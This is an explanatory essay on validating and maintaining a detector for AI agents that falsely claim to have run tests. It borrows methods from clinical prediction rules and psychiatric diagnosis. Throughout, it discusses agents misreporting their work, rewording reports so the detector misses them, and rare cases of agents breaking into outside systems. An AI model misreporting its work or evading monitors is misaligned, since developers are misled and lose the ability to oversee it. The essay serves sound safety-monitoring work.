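### Getting more out of a dozen cases

Setting aside half of 12 cases leaves only six to build a detector and six to test it. Collins and colleagues advise against splitting small datasets, because it leaves too few cases to build a good model or to test it. They prefer methods that use every case for both building and testing.

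Leave-one-incident-out testing is cross-validation with a whole incident left out in each round. If 12 cases come from six incidents, a team runs six rounds and then builds the final detector from all 12 cases. Collins and colleagues describe a large-scale version for a model that predicts which covid-19 patients will get worse. The developers had data on 74,944 patients from nine regions of the UK. They repeatedly built the model on eight regions and tested it on the ninth, and its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.77 every time. With six incidents the result would be far less precise, but it might still show that the detector fails on any incident it hasn't seen.

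Bootstrap correction estimates the optimism and subtracts it. Collins and colleagues give the following steps:

1. Build the model on all the cases and measure its apparent performance.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the cases at random, putting each case back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Build a new model on this sample, repeating every step of the original development.
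4. Measure the new model's performance on its own sample and on the full original set. The difference is one estimate of optimism.
5. Repeat at least 500 times, average the estimates, and subtract the average from the apparent performance.

One study compared validation methods on data from a trial with 20,207 patients, using a model with four real predictors of death and ten noise variables. In small samples, the model's apparent AUROC, measured on the same data used to fit it, ranged from 0.7 to almost 1, while the value in the full data was 0.815. Bootstrap-corrected estimates came closest to that value, and estimates from random splits were further from it.

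Bootstrap correction works less well for a detector that memorises its examples. A bootstrap sample of 12 cases contains about eight different ones, so a detector built from it has already seen all but about four of the full set. If it catches every case it has seen and 65% of the rest, the estimated optimism will be about 12 points. The correction will then lower recall from 100% to 88%, although recall on new cases is only 65%. Leaving whole incidents out when building the detector, and testing on those, avoids this error as long as the other incidents contain no near-duplicates of the test cases.

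Neither method can repair a definition drawn from all 12 cases. Each case the team leaves out still fits the definition, because the team wrote the definition to fit it. If the definition excludes partial test runs, there are none among the 12, and resampling cannot produce one. *Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures* (2026), a study of antibiotic resistance, has a milder version of this problem. The researchers chose their model's settings once, using the whole development set, instead of choosing them again in each bootstrap round, so they describe the optimism they measured as a lower bound.

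A program could write a new definition in each round from the remaining cases, much as an automatic prompt optimiser can write a new prompt. Cemri and colleagues used AdaMAST's categories to pick the best of several attempts at a task. As a check, they had AdaMAST generate the taxonomy again for each of five folds, excluding the task types held out in that fold. On the two agent systems where there was still room to improve, accuracy was at least as good as before. This is evidence that the categories were not merely fitted to the tasks used to test them, but it doesn't show whether they cover failures that never occurred in the collection.

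### Wear on a reused held-out set

Choosing the best of several detectors by their scores on held-out cases also inflates the measured recall. If five independent versions each have a true recall of 65%, the best score on 40 held-out failures will be about 9 percentage points too high on average.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show that using a holdout set to choose features can greatly inflate the accuracy measured on it, even with plenty of data. They simulated 20,000 cases with 10,000 features each and labelled every case at random, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new cases. They split the cases evenly into a training set and a holdout set, kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set.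 Neither cross-validation nor bootstrapping would have solved the problem.

Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which keeps the analyst from accessing the holdout data directly. The analyst submits a question, such as how accurate a classifier is, and Thresholdout compares the answers from the training and holdout sets. If they are close, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the holdout answer with some random noise added. After a fixed number of these holdout answers, it stops answering questions. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting to the holdout set.

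The method suits large datasets. The simulation used a threshold of 4 percentage points, but with 40 held-out failures, chance alone can move measured recall by 15 points in either direction, so a 4-point difference would be uninformative. A small team is better off dividing its fresh failures into batches and using each batch for one test. After the test, the team can use the batch for development, where the misses will be valuable.

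### From accurate predictions to better outcomes

Medicine has a standard sequence for developing and testing prediction rules. Researchers derive a rule from one group of patients, check it internally with a method such as the bootstrap, test it externally on other patients, and finally study whether using it improves care. Cowley and colleagues describe five levels of evidence for these rules. A rule that has only been derived is at the lowest level, and they advise against using it on patients in most circumstances. After a successful test in one new setting, doctors can use it cautiously for similar patients. After successful tests in varied settings, they can trust its predictions. The two highest levels require evidence that the rule improves decisions, in one setting and then in several.

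The Epic Sepsis Model shows why external validation matters. Many American hospitals use it to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three outside studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) cites earlier research in which the model had 33% recall and 12% precision at standard alert settings. Overfitting is only one possible reason for the gap, since hospitals also differ in their patients and records.

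An updated version of the sepsis model did better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems. Precision was still low, and the model produced many alerts. The researchers recommend that each institution run its own validation.

Even a high AUROC would not show that patients benefit. To test for benefit, Cowley and colleagues recommend a before-and-after study or a trial that randomly assigns whole hospitals to use the rule or not. They describe the success of the Ottawa Ankle Rule, which helps doctors decide who needs an X-ray after an ankle injury. It reduced both X-rays and the cost of care.

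A company could evaluate its detector for false test reports in a similar way, by randomly choosing which development teams see the flags and counting how often untested code reaches customers in each group. Even a detector with excellent recall might make no difference, for instance if developers ignore the flags after a week of false alarms.

### Failures that cannot wait

Validating a detector on fresh cases takes time, and some failures are too serious for a team to leave the detector off until the validation is done. If an agent breaks into outside systems once in 100,000 runs, finding 36 fresh cases would mean searching about 3.6 million runs.

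The team can deploy the detector immediately and report its recall as unknown. A monitor that catches some failures is better than none, as long as the false alarms are tolerable, and the team can measure precision within days by reading what the detector flags. An honest summary would be: "The detector flags all 12 known cases. In the first week, 26 of its 44 flags were real. We do not know what share of new failures it finds."

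If the company doesn't know the detector's recall, it can act on a flag, but it can't treat the absence of flags as evidence of safety. A new model with no flagged transcripts may be safe, or the detector may be missing its failures. The company would need to estimate recall before using the lack of flags to justify releasing the model. The 26 confirmed failures are also only a minimum count.

The team can start collecting its test set on the day of release. When it learns of a failure from a source other than the detector, such as a complaint, an outside researcher or a random check, it adds the case before anyone looks at whether the detector flagged it. Failures that only the detector found stay out, since by definition it caught them all. At one eligible case a week, the team would have 36 in a little over eight months. Until then, it has to avoid using those cases to improve the detector.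 That will be hard if the detector has missed one of them and the failure is still happening. In that case, the team should fix the detector, move the case to the development set and wait longer for the estimate.

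## How a category's meaning shifts after release

Once a detector is in use, teams usually chart its flags over time. Suppose the invented team's chart shows false test reports rising from 2.0% of transcripts in January to 3.0% in July. The agent may be misreporting more often, or the company may have gained different users or switched models. The team may also have widened the definition in May and kept the old name. That would be construct drift, a change in what a category or its detector measures while the name stays the same.

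A change in the mix of tasks could produce the whole rise. If the agent misreports tests in 1% of short tasks and 6% of long ones, and long tasks grow from 20% to 40% of the work, the overall rate goes from 2.0% to 3.0% even though the agent is no worse at either kind of task. The team can check for this by tracking the rates for short and long tasks separately.

Construct drift is harder to notice than the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues observed, which happened while people were still deciding what to look for. After release, people compare one month with another and assume that the category's meaning has not changed.

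### When the detector becomes the definition

Suppose management sets a target of halving false test reports. It can only count the detector's flags, so engineers adjust the agent until the flags fall by half. If the agent now writes that it "verified the change" instead of claiming to have run tests, the detector may miss it, and developers may be misled as often as before. After a year of this, people use "reports tests it never ran" to mean whatever the detector flags, and they no longer count the failures it misses as part of the category.

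Psychiatry has had a similar problem with the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American handbook of diagnostic criteria. *The Phenomenology of Major Depression* compares the DSM criteria for depression with 19 textbooks published between 1899 and 1956. The criteria cover ten of the 18 symptoms and signs described in the textbooks. Slow or hesitant speech appears in 17 of the textbooks and anxiety in 14, but neither is in the criteria. The textbook writers may have borrowed from one another, so their descriptions may not be independent.

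The paper argues that such gaps are harmless if psychiatrists treat the criteria as a practical way to identify depression, but that the profession came to treat the criteria as depression itself. According to the paper, clinicians and researchers typically assess only the symptoms on the list.

Research on toxic language also depends heavily on one online service, Perspective API, which scores how toxic a text is. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement, including in evaluations of language models. If most studies use it, a model's "toxicity" is in practice its Perspective score, and most results will leave out insults that Perspective scores low.

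### When the detector collects the next cases

A team that wants more examples will usually look among the flagged transcripts, because failures are easiest to find there. Suppose an archive contains 500 false reports that mention "tests" and 500 that use vaguer wording. If the detector flags 90% of the first kind and 20% of the second, the team's new examples will be 450 reports that mention "tests" and 100 vague ones. Vague reports would then make up 18% of the new examples, compared with half of the failures in the archive.

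Anyone who reads the file will conclude that vague reports are a minor problem. If the team picks 12 cases from it at random for the next prompt, it will get about two vague ones on average, and none about 9% of the time. The next detector may then be even worse at catching vague reports. If it catches 95% of the plain reports and 10% of the vague ones, vague reports will make up just under 10% of the file it produces.

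The file also makes the detector's recall look too high. The original detector catches 55% of all failures, but it would catch 77% of new failures chosen to match the file's mix. If the team knew the recall for each kind, it could correct the counts by dividing 450 by 0.9 and 100 by 0.2, which gives 500 of each. But the team can learn those rates only from failures that it found without the detector, and no correction can recover the count for a kind that the detector never catches.

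Named categories can steer research in the same way without any software. The fourth edition of the DSM had specific diagnoses for anorexia and bulimia, and a leftover category, "eating disorder not otherwise specified", for other serious cases. Fairburn and Bohn (2005), in *Eating disorder NOS (EDNOS)*, report that the leftover category was the most common eating disorder diagnosis in routine practice, yet researchers had barely studied it and had never studied its treatment.

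### When a closed list absorbs unfamiliar failures

A judge model that has to choose from a fixed list can put a new kind of failure in an existing category. The judge in *CocoaBench* had nine categories covering reasoning, tool use and vision, and was told to use "other" only when "truly nothing fits". It chose "other" in fewer than 0.5% of runs, which would be at most three of the 712 failed runs in the main analysis.

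The list may be almost complete. The benchmark's developers wrote it after studying runs by several agent systems on 153 tasks, a much broader base than 12 transcripts. They also made the categories wide. "Incorrect reasoning" covers both solving an easier problem than the one set and following a flawed strategy, so few failed runs would fall outside it.

But the instructions alone could produce the same figure. A judge that accepts partial matches will nearly always find one among nine broad categories, even for a failure the developers had never seen. The judge also had no screenshots, although visual errors made up 29% of the labels it assigned. It would have had little chance of recognising a new kind of failure visible only on the screen.

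Two of the paper's examples show how easily one failure can fit different categories. In both, the Codex agent answers the same question about a business dashboard with May and a profit margin of 26.0%. Under "format error", the paper counts this as a correct answer to half of the question, with the other half missing. Under "missing visual perception", it gives the correct answer as March and 15.3%. The two accounts can't both be right, but each sounds plausible under its own heading. The paper presents them as illustrations rather than as a test of the judge.

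Deleting a category, such as "anti-bot barriers", and rerunning the judge could help choose between the two readings. If the runs that had only that label move to "other", the judge can recognise a failure that isn't on its list. If they mostly move to "incorrect reasoning", the 0.5% is weak evidence that the list is complete.

Psychiatrists had the opposite experience with eating disorders. *The severity and status of eating disorder NOS* (Fairburn, Cooper and colleagues, 2007) reports that 60% of 170 consecutive patients belonged in the leftover category. Their illness closely resembled bulimia in nature, duration and severity. A leftover category that large is awkward for doctors, but it made the gaps in the named diagnoses hard to ignore.

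### Anorexia under old and new criteria

The fifth edition of the DSM, published in 2013, loosened the criteria for anorexia. It no longer required women who had begun menstruating to have missed at least three periods in a row. It also replaced the guideline of 85% of expected weight with "significantly low" weight.

In *A retrospective study of the impact of DSM-5 on the diagnosis*, Caudle, Pang and colleagues (2015) measured how DSM-5 affected the diagnoses of 285 patients at a Melbourne eating disorder clinic. A researcher used the patients' records to diagnose each of them under both DSM-5 and the previous edition.

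| Diagnosis | Fourth edition | Fifth edition |
|---|---|---|
| Anorexia | 130 | 195 |
| Bulimia | 56 | 58 |
| Leftover categories | 99 | 32 |

The number of anorexia cases grew by half among the same patients. Of the 65 reclassified as having anorexia, 49 had not met the old requirement about missed periods.

Some of the increase depends on how Caudle and colleagues read "significantly low". They included some people above the usual underweight threshold, for example because they had lost weight rapidly, and they acknowledge that these cases could also be called "atypical anorexia". But studies outside clinics also found an increase. *Feeding and eating disorders in the DSM-5 era* describes one in which recoding data on 2,825 women raised the share who had ever had anorexia from 2.2% to 3.6%.

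The meaning of a diagnosis can also shift without much change to its written criteria. *Autism spectrum disorder* argues that the core criteria for autism have stayed in place while clinicians have applied them more loosely. An early survey of children in Middlesex, England, found autism in 4 out of 10,000, compared with 1 in 57 in recent data on British schoolchildren.

Researchers disagree about how much of the rise in autism comes from changes in diagnosis. *Autism prevalence and the limits of diagnostic expansion* cites an estimate that such changes account for 26.4% of the growth in California's caseload between 1992 and 2005. *Diagnostic inflation in autism spectrum disorder* cites a Danish study that attributed about 60% of an increase to reporting practices. These estimates don't contradict each other, because they cover different places and causes. Applying a diagnosis more loosely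 also isn't necessarily a mistake. *Changes in the profile of adults diagnosed as autistic since 2010* notes that doctors may have become better at recognising autism in women, but that diagnosis may also have become too inclusive.

### Too narrow and too broad

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, names two threats to any measure of a construct and says that every assessment suffers from both. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct.

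In the example of the 12 transcripts, the definition underrepresents the construct if it leaves out partial test runs. The detector has construct-irrelevant variance if it also responds to something else the 12 have in common. Since 11 of them came from complaints, many may contain an annoyed user. A prompt tuned on them could flag conversations with annoyed users even when the agent ran every test.

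A revision that catches more failures can also add false positives. If the team widens the prompt to cover any claim of checking without a test in the log, the detector will catch "verified the change", but it will also flag an agent that checked the change by reading the code and said so.

What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct being measured. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American teachers had adopted as a standard. Similarly, whether an agent knew its report was false is irrelevant to "misled the developer" but matters a great deal for "lied to the developer". Anthropic's revised diagnosis of its cybersecurity incidents depended on a question of this kind. If a team starts asking about the agent's knowledge but keeps the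 old category name, its figures from before and after the change measure different things.

### Whether equal behaviour gets an equal score

To compare January with July, the team needs what psychologists call measurement invariance. *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument* describes it as the degree to which questions have the same meaning and measure the same thing in the same way across groups. For the detector, the groups are the two months, so a false report in July should be as likely to trigger a flag as an equally misleading one in January.

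Invariance can fail for a single question or cue. *Factor Structure, Reliability and Measurement Invariance of the Alberta Context Tool* describes item bias, in which groups with the same underlying level answer an item differently on average. When this develops over time, it is called item drift.

In all 12 founding cases, the agent used the word "tests". Suppose the detector relies entirely on that word and 3% of transcripts contain a false report in both months. In January, 80% of the false reports use the word, so the detector flags 2.4% of transcripts. After a model update, only 40% use it, so the detector flags 1.2%. The failure rate seems to have halved, although it hasn't changed and nobody has edited the detector or the definition.

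Some comparisons remain valid after a partial loss of invariance. Suppose the detector scores transcripts from 0 to 100, and a new log format adds five points to every score. Transcripts with false reports still score higher than the others by the same amount, so the team can still study whether high scores go with long tasks. But more transcripts now cross the threshold, so the team can't use the flags to tell whether the failure has become more common. *Assessing and accounting for measurement in intensive longitudinal studies* makes the same distinction. Correlations require equal "loadings", meaning that scores respond equally strongly to the construct, and comparing averages also requires equal "intercepts", meaning that scores start from the same level.

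### Running both versions on the same transcripts

To detect drift, the team can keep an anchor set, a fixed collection of labelled transcripts that nobody uses for development. It might store 500 transcripts from January with their full logs and rerun the detector on them whenever the prompt or the underlying model changes. A language model's answers can vary a little between runs, so the team should first measure how much the count moves when nothing has changed. If the detector flagged 60 transcripts in January and flags 72 in July, and the difference is larger than that normal variation, the detector has changed. The team can also mix anchor transcripts into its annotators' work without telling them, to check whether they have become stricter or more lenient.

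When the definition changes, the team runs the old and new versions on the same current transcripts:

| | January transcripts | July transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Version 2 | Not yet run | 3.0% |

The chart shows a rise of 1.0 percentage point, which splits into two parts:

3.0 − 2.0 = (1.8 − 2.0) + (3.0 − 1.8) = −0.2 + 1.2

The new definition adds 1.2 points, while the behaviour fell by 0.2 points as measured by version 1. Without version 1's July figure, the team would have reported that the agent was getting worse.

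It also helps to run version 2 on the January transcripts, which fills in the empty cell. Suppose it flags 2.6% of them. The behaviour then rose by 0.4 points under the new definition, even though it fell under the old one. If version 2 flags everything that version 1 does plus exaggerated partial test runs, the agent would have invented whole test runs less often but exaggerated partial ones twice as often, in 1.2% of transcripts, up from 0.6%.

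The fall of 0.2 points could also be due to chance. With 5,000 transcripts a month, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 0.3. With 100,000 a month, it runs from a fall of about 0.1 to a fall of 0.3. The effect of the definition is easier to measure because both versions are applied to the same transcripts. Even with 5,000 transcripts, the interval for this effect is about 0.9 to 1.5 points if version 2 flags every transcript that version 1 flags.

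The team should compare individual transcripts as well as totals. In *Comparison of DSM-5 and proposed ICD-11 criteria for PTSD with DSM-IV*, Kuester, Köhler and colleagues (2017) assessed 100 German military personnel for post-traumatic stress disorder. Under each edition of the DSM, 56 people met the criteria, but only 45 met both sets. Eleven gained the diagnosis under the newer edition and 11 lost it. The study used a different questionnaire for each edition, so some of these changes may be noise.

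*PTSD or not PTSD?* reports a similar pattern among survivors of the 2011 attacks in Norway, comparing the criteria in the DSM's fifth edition with those proposed for the World Health Organization's classification. Thirty-six people met the DSM criteria and 35 met the proposed ones, but only 26 met both. Two versions of a detector could likewise each flag 2.0% of transcripts while disagreeing about a large share of the flagged transcripts.

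An anchor set can reveal a change in the detector but not a change in how agents word their reports, because its transcripts are all from January. In the "tests" example, the detector would score the same on the anchor set in July, even though the false reports it misses would triple from 0.6% of new transcripts to 1.8%. The team therefore also needs to label a fresh random sample from time to time and estimate recall again. The −0.2 in the calculation is a change in behaviour only if version 1's recall and false alarm rate stayed the same.

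*Neonatal Jaundice and Autism* describes a Swedish twin study that used a standard parent interview as a constant measure of autism symptoms. Registered diagnoses increased while the symptoms parents reported stayed level. The paper objects that parents' recollections of children born in different years may not be comparable. A safety team with complete logs can apply a new definition to old cases without relying on anyone's memory.

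It does have to keep the old detector working, which may not be possible if another company runs it. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active until December 31, 2026, and its operators won't offer direct help with moving to a replacement. Researchers who want to continue a series of toxicity scores need to run the old and new tools on the same texts before the service ends, because afterwards they will have only the Perspective scores that somebody saved.

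### Versions instead of a frozen definition

A first definition based on a few cases is often too narrow, which is a problem if a team forbids changes to avoid drift. Even if the 12 founding cases had been a random sample, they would have had a 28% chance of missing a form that makes up 10% of failures. The team's search for the word "tests" made such gaps more likely. A fixed definition would permanently exclude partial test runs because none of the first 12 transcripts happened to include one that the reviewers agreed to count.

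The change to the criteria for anorexia also suggests that a revision can be an improvement. Caudle and colleagues found that the old criteria excluded many patients only because of details such as the requirement of missed periods. Their study had no independent standard, so it doesn't establish that the new criteria are more accurate.

Messick calls validation "a continuing process" because the meaning of a score may not hold in new groups and settings. A safety team should therefore give each definition a version number and keep recording changes after release. The chart should show a break where version 2 begins and plot both versions for a few months of overlap. Version 2 also needs its own held-out cases, including some of the kind it newly covers.

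Jarmak ties each verdict to the version of the checker that produced it. For agents' memories, Jarmak keeps the original record unaltered and rebuilds any summary from it when the format changes, because details deleted in an earlier rewrite can't be restored. A team that stores only "flagged" or "not flagged" also loses the details, so it can't find out how version 2 of its checker would have classified January's cases.

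Each revision requires a new round of labelling, so it makes sense to collect small changes and release them together, perhaps twice a year. A serious new failure needs to be counted sooner, so the team can give it its own provisional category and start counting it immediately, without changing the meaning of the old category.
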